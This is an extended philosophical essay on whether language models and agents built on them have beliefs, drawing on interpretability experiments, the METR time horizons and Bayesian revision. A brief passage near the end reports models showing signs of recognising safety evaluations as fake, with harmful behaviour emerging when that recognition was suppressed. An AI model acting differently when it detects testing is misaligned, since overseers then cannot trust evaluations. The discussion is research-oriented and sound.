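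The grocer's third arrangement already does something similar. It searches the database, finds no crackers, and changes both what it says and what it orders. The database may be wrong, but so may a person who checks the shelf through a security camera. Shanahan places systems with bodies closest to the word's original use, but in the pot example he values the way behaviour changes in response to what the speaker finds out. A database search can change behaviour in this way just as looking can, at least for facts about stock.

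### Information that nothing can act on

A disagreement on the forum LessWrong concerns the step from the network to the agent. *Scattered thoughts on what it means for an LLM to believe* records a two-hour conversation between three people about which things believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They agreed that the tower doesn't, although its location makes the claim true, and that an agent does if it books travel and a hotel in Paris when asked for a trip to the tower.

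Max Heitmann, a co-founder of the AI safety group Aether, and the writer of the notes disagreed about whether a language model on its own has beliefs. Heitmann said it doesn't, because it can't act on the information it has. The writer thought that correctly completing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" already amounts to some kind of belief.

Heitmann then softened his position in the comments. Completely paralysed people can't act on many of their beliefs but still have them, so he suggested it may be enough that a model would act on the information if it could act at all. He still thought one correct completion was weak evidence of this, and wanted to see the model rely on the fact in its reasoning. The writer replied that the completion is a very good predictor of whether an agent built from the model will book flights to Paris.

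The paralysis comparison has the awkward consequence that encyclopedias have beliefs too, if a belief is anything that would guide action once someone connected it to a program that acts. Shanahan accepts that a model "contains" knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, and a programmer could also connect an encyclopedia to a flight-booking program.

The programmer has to add more to an encyclopedia than to a language model. With an encyclopedia, the added program must work out that the tower's location matters, find the article, and infer that the flight should go to Paris. A language model needs only a short loop, because its own computation can get from the request to the booking. In this respect it is more like the paralysed person than the encyclopedia. But the paralysed person also wants things, whereas the network has no trip to arrange until somebody's request appears in its context.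 If a belief is a state that guides action towards what a system wants, then the information in the weights is suited to be a belief but isn't one until something uses it.

### Whether producing text is enough

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the worry that a language model can't do enough to have beliefs and desires. One of their answers is that engineers have already connected such models to robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can find a bag of potato chips on a counter and pick it up. Their more interesting answer is that text alone offers a rich enough range of actions. People do a great deal by writing, and someone whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires.

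A chatbot seems to act by producing text, since its words can make a user sell shares or reorder crackers. This reasoning doesn't extend to the network alone, which only produces probabilities that may never reach a reader. Text counts as action when it changes something and the result can influence what the system does next.

As evidence that models can plan in text, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment that Mei and colleagues published in 2024. It included the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. An older version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after playing the responder. A version based on GPT-4 did not change its offer, but it tended to ask for less as the responder after playing the proposer. Earlier turns evidently affected later choices, but it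 is less clear whether either version wanted money, since imitating how people play after switching roles could produce the same results.

Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a request into smaller tasks, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification, but they also give three reasons for doubt: the user supplies the goal, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and training may give a model a patchwork of tendencies instead of one ordered set of goals. The lack of memory is the easiest to fix, as the grocer's fourth arrangement shows. The other two problems concern desire more than belief.

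Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and defend the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They treat the objection that it has no body as one of many claims that it "lacks" something a mind needs, and they think the demand for a body is misplaced. They distinguish two charitable versions of the objection: that ChatGPT can't update its beliefs in response to evidence from the world, and that it has no causal connection to the world.

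Taken separately, neither of these complaints obviously requires a body to answer. The grocer's chatbot can revise its answer when he reports an empty shelf, although it has to rely on his report. Even the network has an indirect causal connection to Paris, because people who had been there wrote some of its training text. The kennel example shows that such a connection may be too loose to establish what a word is about, so the particular connection needs examining, but adding a robot arm would not necessarily improve it.

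Cappelen and Dever also criticise the argument that a system is "just" autocomplete, an argument that essentially repeats the redescription fallacy. This criticism has less force against Shanahan's position, since he thinks that a system built on a next-token predictor can come closer and closer to fitting the ordinary use of "belief".

### How long agents can keep at a task

An agent that took only one step would give an observer few chances to see whether it uses what it finds out. The best-known measure of how well agents do longer tasks is the 50 per cent time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR's researchers run each agent six times on each of over a hundred tasks, fit a curve that relates success to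 task length, and find where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives a horizon of around 110 minutes for leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 (August 2025) reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR had no figures for several other recent models.

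A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon would fail half the time on 16-hour tasks, so the horizon doesn't show that it can be trusted with them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

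The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a program can score. METR likens the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results are considerably worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Running a grocery, with its unreliable suppliers and vague instructions, might therefore be much harder for an agent than one would expect from the headline figure.

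METR always tests a model together with a program that gives it tools and manages the loop, so a time horizon describes a system that acts and would make no sense for the network alone. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent that succeeds at this must be using information about earlier steps. Its success is good evidence that something in the system tracks the state of the code and guides the agent's actions. It is weaker evidence that the agent would stop if the result were no longer wanted, because METR doesn't change the goal halfway through.

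### The weights, the character, the conversation or the system

If there are beliefs here, it isn't obvious what has them. One candidate is the set of weights, which stays the same across many conversations. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued against this with a small experiment. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. The first believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each article contained ten statements by a single author, and the text never mentioned the author's type.

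Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and had it generate new ones. About 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second, and the remaining 36 per cent fitted only the third. A probe that read the network's internal activity halfway through an article could identify the author's type 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for articles by the first kind of author, 89 per cent of the statements it generated matched that kind of author's beliefs.

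The network as a whole therefore had no consistent view of its toy world, but within an article it represented what the current author would say, and that representation affected its output. Andreas concluded that a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs has no beliefs as a whole, and that any beliefs belong to the individual agents it models in a given context.

His experiment predates the chatbots that companies now train extensively to respond as one consistent assistant, and he designed his toy authors to disagree. Hardly any real author disputes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a modern model may give that answer in almost any context. His argument is more convincing for topics people disagree about.

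It makes the character a natural second candidate. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that people describe a chatbot as playing a role. Shanahan later explained that this framing lets people use words like "believes" fairly freely, much as they do for a character in a play. Andreas imagines a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it well, a model has to infer what else a person with this strange opinion would believe. The opinion belongs to the imagined author, and the model can produce it without treating it as true in other contexts.

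If the grocer's agent plays a shop assistant who thinks the shelf is empty, and orders forty packets, forty real packets arrive. The role explains which states guide the agent's behaviour, and those states can have real effects even if the shop assistant is as fictional as Hamlet. A human actor also has beliefs of their own besides the character's, but Andreas's experiment gives no reason to expect that a network must.

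In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favours the view that users talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory that the conversation provides. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to it, meaning that one can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs. By this standard, even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about a flat. The term lets him ask what holds these states without first settling whether they are genuine beliefs.

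In a blog post about the paper, Congdon explains how Chalmers rules out the alternatives. The weights are only numbers and can't compute anything until hardware runs them. Chalmers also rejects a particular set of chips, because providers run many conversations on the same chips and move conversations to other chips without the user noticing. Another possibility is a virtual instance, which different machines run at different times. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart, which is a single cart with definite contents even though hardware around the world maintains it. But a company can switch to another model during a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of computations that each receive the conversation so far from the previous one.

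Congdon doubts that a thread is enough to unify an agent. A program could in principle alternate between two models at each token, and he expects the replies would still be coherent. A user can also tell a chatbot to play a villain, or to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The conversation then continues without the character who seemed to have opinions.

The alternating models are not a serious problem for Chalmers, because the record passed from one part of a thread to the next connects them. The change of role is more troublesome. Adding one sentence to the same record can lead to very different behaviour, so beliefs may not persist even when the conversation continues. A thread is also too narrow for the grocer's long-running agent, which writes a note about the supplier in one conversation and can rely on it in several later ones.

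That leaves the whole system, whose boundary is hard to draw. Trott discusses a thought experiment by Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark about Otto, a man with a very poor memory who writes down everything he learns. When Otto walks to a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as someone else would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, so the notebook can be part of Otto's mind. A critic might object that the whole internet would then be part of the mind of anyone with a phone. Trott suggests including in the system only the components that matter for the behaviour one wants to explain.

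For the grocer's agent, this gives different answers for different facts. The information that crackers are food is in the weights, the information that the shelf is empty is in the context, and the information that the supplier is closed on Mondays is in the notes. Deleting the notes would remove only the information about the supplier. But the weights, context and notes don't do anything by themselves. The running system is the smallest thing that both contains the information and acts on it, so it is the best candidate for a believer if belief has to guide action. The role it is playing and the conversation so far still matter, because they affect which information it uses.

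### Answers that change with the wording

Even a carefully chosen candidate for having beliefs is a poor one if its answers change whenever someone rephrases a question. Shanahan and others point out that small changes to a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its outputs as different means to one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

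They suggest two replies. One is that each session creates a separate agent. If someone asks a model for a poem one day and a game of chess the next, the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Its beliefs and desires may explain its moves very well, even though the agent in another session of the same model would have different ones. This reply fits Chalmers's threads, and it also covers Congdon's villain, since an instruction to play a new part gives the system a reason to behave differently.

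It doesn't cover a change that should make no difference, such as rewording a question. Suppose the grocer asks his agent whether the shelf is empty, and it says yes. He then opens a new session with the same stock records and asks whether any crackers are left, and it says yes again. If we treat these as two agents with opposite beliefs, knowing what the first believed won't help us predict the second, and attributing beliefs would become pointless if every rewording produced a new believer.

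The other reply is that the goal stays the same and the system says things it doesn't believe. A model that aims to please its users might give the grocer whatever answer each question seems to invite. Its statements would then conflict even though its beliefs did not. This explanation could explain away any inconsistency, so it needs support from something other than the statements. If the agent tells the grocer that there are plenty of crackers but orders more whenever the database shows none, its orders are evidence of a stable belief that its answers conceal. If the orders also change with the wording, the case for such a belief is much weaker.

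Goldstein and Levinstein propose varying the prompts in game experiments to see which strategies stay the same. Researchers can also compare a model's answers with its internal activity, which they can record in far more detail than any animal's. If the same internal state tracked the stock under both wordings, and changing that state changed the orders, the conflicting answers would be a weaker reason to deny that the system has a belief.

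## Internal states that represent the world

An engineer who searched the grocer's agent would probably find many internal states that correlate with the shop's stock, but most of them would not be beliefs. Dust on the shelves also correlates with the stock. It settles where there are no packets, so a thick layer in the crackers' place means that they ran out some time ago. But the dust plays no part in running the shop, and it makes no sense to call it mistaken about the stock.

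### From information to belief

On the strictest definition, from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that the shelf is empty only if the shelf is certain to be empty given that state. Other philosophers, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, require only that the state make an empty shelf more likely. On the looser definition at least, information is everywhere, since almost everything has effects from which an informed observer could learn about it.

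A state needs more than this to represent something. According to Millière and Buckner, the system has to use the information the state carries, so that changing the state would change the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the state is about. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong. Suppose a nerve cell in a frog fires when a fly goes past, and occasionally when a bee does. If the cell represents whatever makes it fire, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution is to ask what the cell is for. Snapping at flies helped frogs survive, so the cell's function is to detect flies, and firing at a bee is an error. In a neural network, training can take the place of evolution, because it preserves internal states that help the network produce the right output.

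A representation can still fall short of being a belief if it drives only one response. Whatever registers the food cup in Hershberger's chicks, for example, seems to drive only one.

### The Othello experiment

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for representations in a network small enough to study in detail. They trained it on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Every move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

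The network, called Othello-GPT, was trained only to predict the next move in lists such as "F5 D6 C3", which came from 20 million games of random legal moves. It received no other information, such as the rules, a picture of the board or even the fact that C4 is below B4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

Memorised move lists can't explain how well the network predicts legal moves. The researchers removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new network on the rest. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time. It may have met some of the positions in training, because players can reach the same position by different routes.

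The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to predict whether a given square was empty, black or white from the network's internal activity after a list of moves. The best probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe, trained on the same layer of a network with random weights, was wrong 26.2 per cent of the time. Even a random network preserves some information about the moves, so the comparison suggests that training made the board easier to recover from the network's activity and that the probe wasn't computing it entirely by itself.

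A probe's success in recovering the board from Othello-GPT's internal states doesn't quite prove that the model represents the board. Training might only have made the list of moves easier to extract from those states. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe that learned the rules in its own training could then work out the board from the moves, even if Othello-GPT never represents it.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the internal activity, for example to turn the disc on E6 from white to black. They adjusted the activity x in small steps until the probe reported the board they wanted, B′:

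x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. The process is much like training a probe, except that the activity changes and the probe stays fixed. The researchers had to repeat the edit at every later layer, because the next layer tended to restore the real colour using information from earlier in the game.

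The researchers compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted as mistakes both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Across 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of mistakes per position from 2.68 to 0.12. Across another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

If only the probe had computed the board position, editing the state it reads would be unlikely to have produced the right new moves. The impossible positions also make it unlikely that the edits just put the network into the state for some other game from its training. The edits also show what an error looks like, since the edited state misrepresents the game in progress and the network's predictions are wrong in exactly the way one would expect from that mistake.

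Later work strengthened the finding. Linear probes, which only weigh and add up the activity, had failed on Othello-GPT, with an error above 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that they work on the same network when each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and reported that they could match the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without using labelled examples.

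Othello-GPT, which people often say has a world model, represents the present board position and uses it to predict a legal move. There is much weaker evidence that it has a world model in the sense that matters for planning, which is a representation from which a system can predict what its actions would lead to. Millière and Buckner cite research suggesting that the network tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that are reliable on average, and they know of no evidence that it plays out future moves. It also isn't trying to win or to bring anything else about, so it has no beliefs about the board under the definition that ties belief to what a system wants.

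### Looking for truth inside a language model

Researchers have looked in ordinary language models for a more general internal sign of whether a statement is true. They give a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record its internal activity, and train a probe to tell the true sentences from the false. If the model has such a sign, researchers could perhaps use it to find out what the model believes on any subject.

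Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 that an internal state must meet four conditions to count as a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise them roughly as follows:

- **Accuracy:** the state marks statements as true when they are true, at least on subjects where one would expect the system to get things right.
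- **Coherence:** the states fit together. If one marks "the shelf is empty" as true, another should mark "the shelf is not empty" as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state does this job in every domain, for crackers as well as for capital cities.
- **Use:** the system typically relies on the state in producing its output.

Early truth probes that worked on plain statements did worse than chance when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on the negations of those statements. A probe that merely detects that "Paris" and "France" belong together would fail in this way, because it would also label "Paris is not in France" as true. Labeling both a statement and its negation as true violates coherence and accuracy.

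Later research by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests another explanation. They found one direction in a model's activity that separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, and a second that also separates them but reverses when the sentence contains a negation. In the invented figures below, the second direction is twice as strong as the first.

| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction | Sum |
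|---|---|---|---|
| "The shelf is empty", when true | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| "The shelf is empty", when false | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| "The shelf is not empty", when true | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| "The shelf is not empty", when false | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A probe trained only on plain statements can learn to read the sum, which separates +3 from −3 perfectly. On negated statements the sum has the wrong sign, so the probe gets every one wrong, even though the general direction would have given the right answers. If this is what happened, the errors came from the probe and don't show that the model failed.

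There is better evidence for uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that sufficiently large models have a direction that separates true from false statements across several datasets. But the direction may not represent truth, because, as Friedman and Duede point out, "widely believed by experts" would pick out nearly the same sentences. To tell which one it represents, researchers would need statements that experts get wrong but the model has some way of getting right, and these are hard to find.

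Even an accurate probe shows only that a model's internal activity contains the information, not that the model uses it. The model's later layers may use other parts of the activity instead. Marks and Tegmark went further and changed a model's internal activity so that it treated false statements as true. This is some evidence of use, though Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on this condition unclear. Sorting sentences into true and false is also a narrow use. If the grocer's agent used a state only for that, the state wouldn't affect how many packets it ordered.

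### States that many inferences can use

In 1978, Stephen Stich proposed a further requirement, that a belief must be able to combine with many of a person's other beliefs to produce new conclusions. He contrasted beliefs with what he called subdoxastic states, which supply information to one process and are cut off from most other thinking. For example, an English speaker's brain may store a rule of grammar and use it to understand sentences. Suppose she also believes that if this rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. The stored rule won't lead her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because it doesn't combine with her beliefs. If she came to believe the rule in a linguistics class, she could draw that conclusion and many others.

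Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested something close to this in Anthropic's Claude models. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from a neuroscience theory. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can access. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe an image that comes to mind, but doesn't notice her brain adjusting her posture.

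To find such states, the researchers worked out, for each word in the model's vocabulary, which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to output that word, either immediately or later on. For each layer ℓ they computed

J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t), for t′ ≥ t,

where h is the model's activity. The average covers a thousand prompts, so J reflects what a state generally disposes the model to say, whatever it is about to say in one particular text. Multiplying a layer's activity by J and then by the model's output weights gives a score for each word. The researchers can also swap two words, by exchanging the strengths of their patterns and leaving the rest of the activity alone.

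Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, swapping that step produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the pattern for "ant" already contains a little of the pattern for "6".

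Stich requires a single state to support many inferences, so a more relevant experiment applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent to China's. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the answer that fit the new word ranked first 76 times, and 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best, and number words worked poorly, mostly because the original word had been only weakly active. Even the stronger swap changed only about half of the answers, far fewer than all of them, but the method finds only concepts that fit in a single token, so it may miss part of the state it is meant to change.

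A subtler problem with the France example is that the pattern stands for a country, which is not something one can believe. The swap changes which country the question is about, and may not change anything the model has learned about France. An experiment with eight short passages comes closer to belief, because a passage either is in Spanish or it isn't. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a question about a Spanish passage made it say that the passage was in French. It also gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello".

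But when the task was to continue the passage, the model went on in fluent Spanish whether or not the researchers made the swap. It could still spot a French sentence they had inserted. The word "Spanish" was about equally easy to detect in all of these tasks, so a probe would have succeeded every time, but only some of the tasks depended on what it detected. The continuation must have relied on other information about the language, perhaps of the kind Stich would call subdoxastic.

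The researchers found the same division with line lengths. When a model continues a text with lines of roughly equal width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has used, but no number showed up in the workspace, and changing the numbers there didn't move the line breaks. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". A speaker can't normally call up her grammar rules by being asked about them, but a question to the model can make information available that had previously been used for one routine task.

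These experiments are the best evidence so far that language models have states that meet Stich's requirement to some degree. They test how a model uses a state within one stretch of text, and don't show that it would keep the state afterwards or revise it for good reasons.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what any of it means, whatever goes on inside it. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never seen anything on land, taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting what each of them will say. It then cuts the cable and replies to one islander in place of the other, and manages small talk well. But when a bear attacks the islander, who has a few sticks and asks how to make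 a weapon out of them, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

A present-day chatbot can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about them, so the story now looks wrong as a prediction about performance. But Bender and Koller's conclusion was about meaning. They held that training on text leaves out the connection between words and the world, and useful advice doesn't prove that the connection exists. The psychologist Stevan Harnad had compared the problem to learning a language from a dictionary alone, where each definition leads only to more words.

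One reply is that other people provide the connection. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that someone can refer to a person or a kind of thing while knowing almost nothing about it, because their use of the word goes back through other speakers to the thing itself. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. The octopus got the word "coconut" from people who had handled coconuts, so its "coconut" may refer to coconuts too. Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and a model may have no intentions. Steffen Koch replies that a model's design can take the place of these intentions, since engineers built it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, partly because young children seem to manage without it.

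This may well show that a model's words refer to things, but it does little to show that the model has beliefs. Mawhorter's parrot also got its investment speech from people who had dealt with stocks. If that is enough for the parrot's word "stocks" to refer to stocks, then a word can refer to something even when no state in the speaker tracks that thing.

Othello-GPT is more relevant to the octopus example. It had no contact with a board, but its internal states came to match one. However, a complete list of moves determines the position of every disc, and ordinary text hardly ever describes a situation so fully. Text may be enough for a model to represent how bears generally behave, but to represent the bear in front of the islander, it needs a report or a camera.

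Training on images links a model's states to things more directly, because light from actual bears helped produce the pictures. But Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about things. As the kennel example showed, pictures don't guarantee that the states are about the right thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière look instead at whether training selected those states for keeping track of the world. They think that training on people's ratings can do this when people prefer accurate answers. On this view, years of islanders rejecting bad advice about coconuts would help the octopus more than unexplained photographs would. But raters reward what seems accurate to them, so the states might acquire the function of tracking what raters accept.

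### Whether internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that matching internal states against a list of conditions is too fragile a way to look for beliefs. They want researchers to begin with what a system does in many different settings. Their model is neuroscience research on fish that produce electric fields and use them to find objects in the dark. Neuroscientists had mapped in detail how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, but they realised that prey produce small, local signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

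Herrmann and Levinstein's main worry about language models concerns acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. The grocer might accept that the shelf is empty and order more crackers, because running out would cost him far more than having a few packets too many. Acceptance guides action, can concern any subject and has to be reasonably consistent, so it could meet most of their conditions for belief. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and should stay the same when only the stakes change. Training a probe on labelled sentences varies neither the stakes nor the evidence, so it doesn't test for this difference.

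This is a serious problem for truth probes. It counts for less against the Othello experiment, which Friedman and Duede describe as early evidence of a "truth direction". Li and colleagues did not claim to have found one, since their probe reads the colours of squares, not the truth of statements. They also judged their edits by the moves the network predicted in 2,000 positions. Friedman and Duede rightly say that the choice of labels affects what a probe finds. Whether a linear probe could read the Othello board depended on whether researchers labelled the squares as black and white or by player, but that choice could not have made the edits produce the right moves.

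Gurnee and colleagues also relied on behaviour. They changed one state and observed its effects across several tasks, which is some of the variation that Friedman and Duede ask for. But they used only short prompts and never varied what depended on the answer. The results don't show whether the model believed that the passage was in Spanish or only accepted it.

Behaviour can also be weak evidence, since just watching Adams's rats press did not reveal which of them were acting out of habit. Language models may also behave differently in a test. During some safety evaluations, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" active in the workspace, and suppressing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the evaluation would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede accept that research on internal states can produce important results, and they too worry about systems that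 act differently when they detect an observer. Their argument is best read as a demand for experiments that combine behavioural and internal evidence.

The grocer's agent would be a good subject for a test that separates belief from acceptance. Suppose an engineer finds an internal state that seems to mean the shelf is empty, and shows that editing it changes the agent's orders. She could then make over-ordering very expensive without changing the stock records. If the agent orders less but the state stays the same, the state is behaving like a belief. If the state switches to "not empty", the agent had only been accepting that the shelf was empty.

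## Storing beliefs and revising them

The engineer's test varies what an order costs and keeps the stock fixed, but in a real shop the stock changes too. If the grocer's agent finds a shelf empty on Monday, it should still act on that information on Tuesday but stop once someone refills the shelf. A language-model agent can keep information in its weights, in its context or in external memory. Depending on which it uses, the same observation could affect its behaviour for months, for an hour or not at all.

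### Looking in the wrong box

Suppose a parrot knows that there is one cracker, in either box A or box B. It gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. It looks in A and finds no cracker. The box is full of shredded paper, so the parrot would overlook a cracker there one time in twenty.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, tells us what the parrot should now think. We multiply each old probability by the chance of finding nothing in A if the cracker were in that box:

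box A: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045  
box B: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The two results add up to 0.145, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities:

box A: 0.045 / 0.145 ≈ 0.31  
box B: 0.1 / 0.145 ≈ 0.69

The parrot should go to B, provided that B is as easy to reach and search. If it overlooked crackers one time in five, they would still be more likely to be in A, with a probability of 0.64, and it should look there again. A and B would be equally likely if it overlooked crackers one time in nine.

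Now suppose the parrot searches B, where it is just as likely to overlook a cracker, and again finds nothing. The two failed searches cancel out, so the probability that the cracker is in A returns to 0.9. If the parrot had instead ruled out each place after one failed search, it would have nowhere left to look.

### The same search in three stores

The grocer's agent could face the same problem if it had a camera and a robot arm in the stockroom. It might start with a probability of 0.9 that the crackers are in box A, because most packing guides in its training text put them there.

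| | Weights | Context | External memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a belief is written | Engineers train the network, usually on many texts | The user, the program or the model adds text | The system saves a note |
| How long it lasts | Until the next training run | Until the session ends or the program drops the text | Until someone deletes or overwrites it |
| What can use it | Every session of the model | This session only | Any session that retrieves the note |
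| How it is corrected | More training, or a direct edit to the weights | Newer text, with the old text usually still there | A changed or deleted note |
| How it fails | It goes out of date, or a correction doesn't spread | It disappears, or conflicts with the weights | Nobody writes it, finds it or updates it |

When the agent looks in A and finds nothing, its weights don't change. *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model has no information about events after its training. A new session with an empty context therefore starts again at 0.9 for A. Engineers could train the network on the failed search, but this would be a lot of work for a fact that stops being true when somebody restocks the box.

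The program immediately adds a line to the context, such as "Opened box A, no crackers visible", and the model can then output a command to open B. The agent doesn't need to store the number 0.69 anywhere, because the context holds the evidence and the network works out what follows from it each time it runs. This makes the revision easy to undo. If a rag turns out to have been covering the camera, adding a sentence about it can make A the top candidate again. But if the program deletes old text to make room, the evidence is lost, and the agent may return to A as if it had never looked there.

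External memory keeps the result for later sessions, but the wording of the note matters. "Box A is empty" turns a probability of 0.31 into zero. If B is also empty, an agent that trusts the note will conclude that there are no crackers, when A is again the best place to look. "A 0.31, B 0.69" keeps the doubt but leaves out the reason for it. If the agent later finds the search in a log, it might count it a second time, lowering A to 0.02. A better note would give the original estimate, what the camera showed and when, so that the agent could later redo the calculation or discard it after a delivery.

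### Revision within the context

Only testing can show whether a model that reads about the failed search would get anywhere near 0.31. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested models from five families that had completed only the first phase of training, predicting text. The researchers put evidence in the context and used a score based on Bayes' theorem to measure how coherently the models' probabilities shifted. Larger and more capable models scored higher. This result only compares models with each other, so even the best may be some way from the correct numbers, but it suggests that training on text alone can produce something like revision in response to evidence.

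Another approach uses the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, which deals with plain beliefs instead of probabilities. *AGM-Bench* turns six of the theory's rules into tests for language models. One rule, Success, requires that an agent believe a new piece of information after revising its beliefs to include it. Another, Consistency, requires that the revised beliefs not contradict each other. In the box case, the agent should accept that it saw no cracker in A. If it instead accepted that there was no cracker in A, it would still satisfy Success, but it would believe more than its observation supports.

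What a model reports may also differ from what it acts on. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* compares the probabilities models give in diagnosis problems with the actions they choose, and looks for cases where the two can't be reconciled. If the grocer's agent reports 0.69 for B but keeps opening A, and both boxes are equally easy to search, either it isn't acting on the reported figure or it isn't trying to find crackers.

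### Beliefs that cannot change

Some philosophers would go further and make the ability to revise part of what a belief is. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues for this in three steps:

1. If someone believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it, then rationally they ought to revise the belief.
2. If someone rationally ought to revise a mental state, then they are able to do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.
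3. So if someone believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it, they are able to revise it.

Helton holds that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it, though people may seldom do so. A state that its owner can't revise must therefore be something else, such as a supposition or a pretence. Revising can mean becoming less sure, suspending judgement or giving the belief up.

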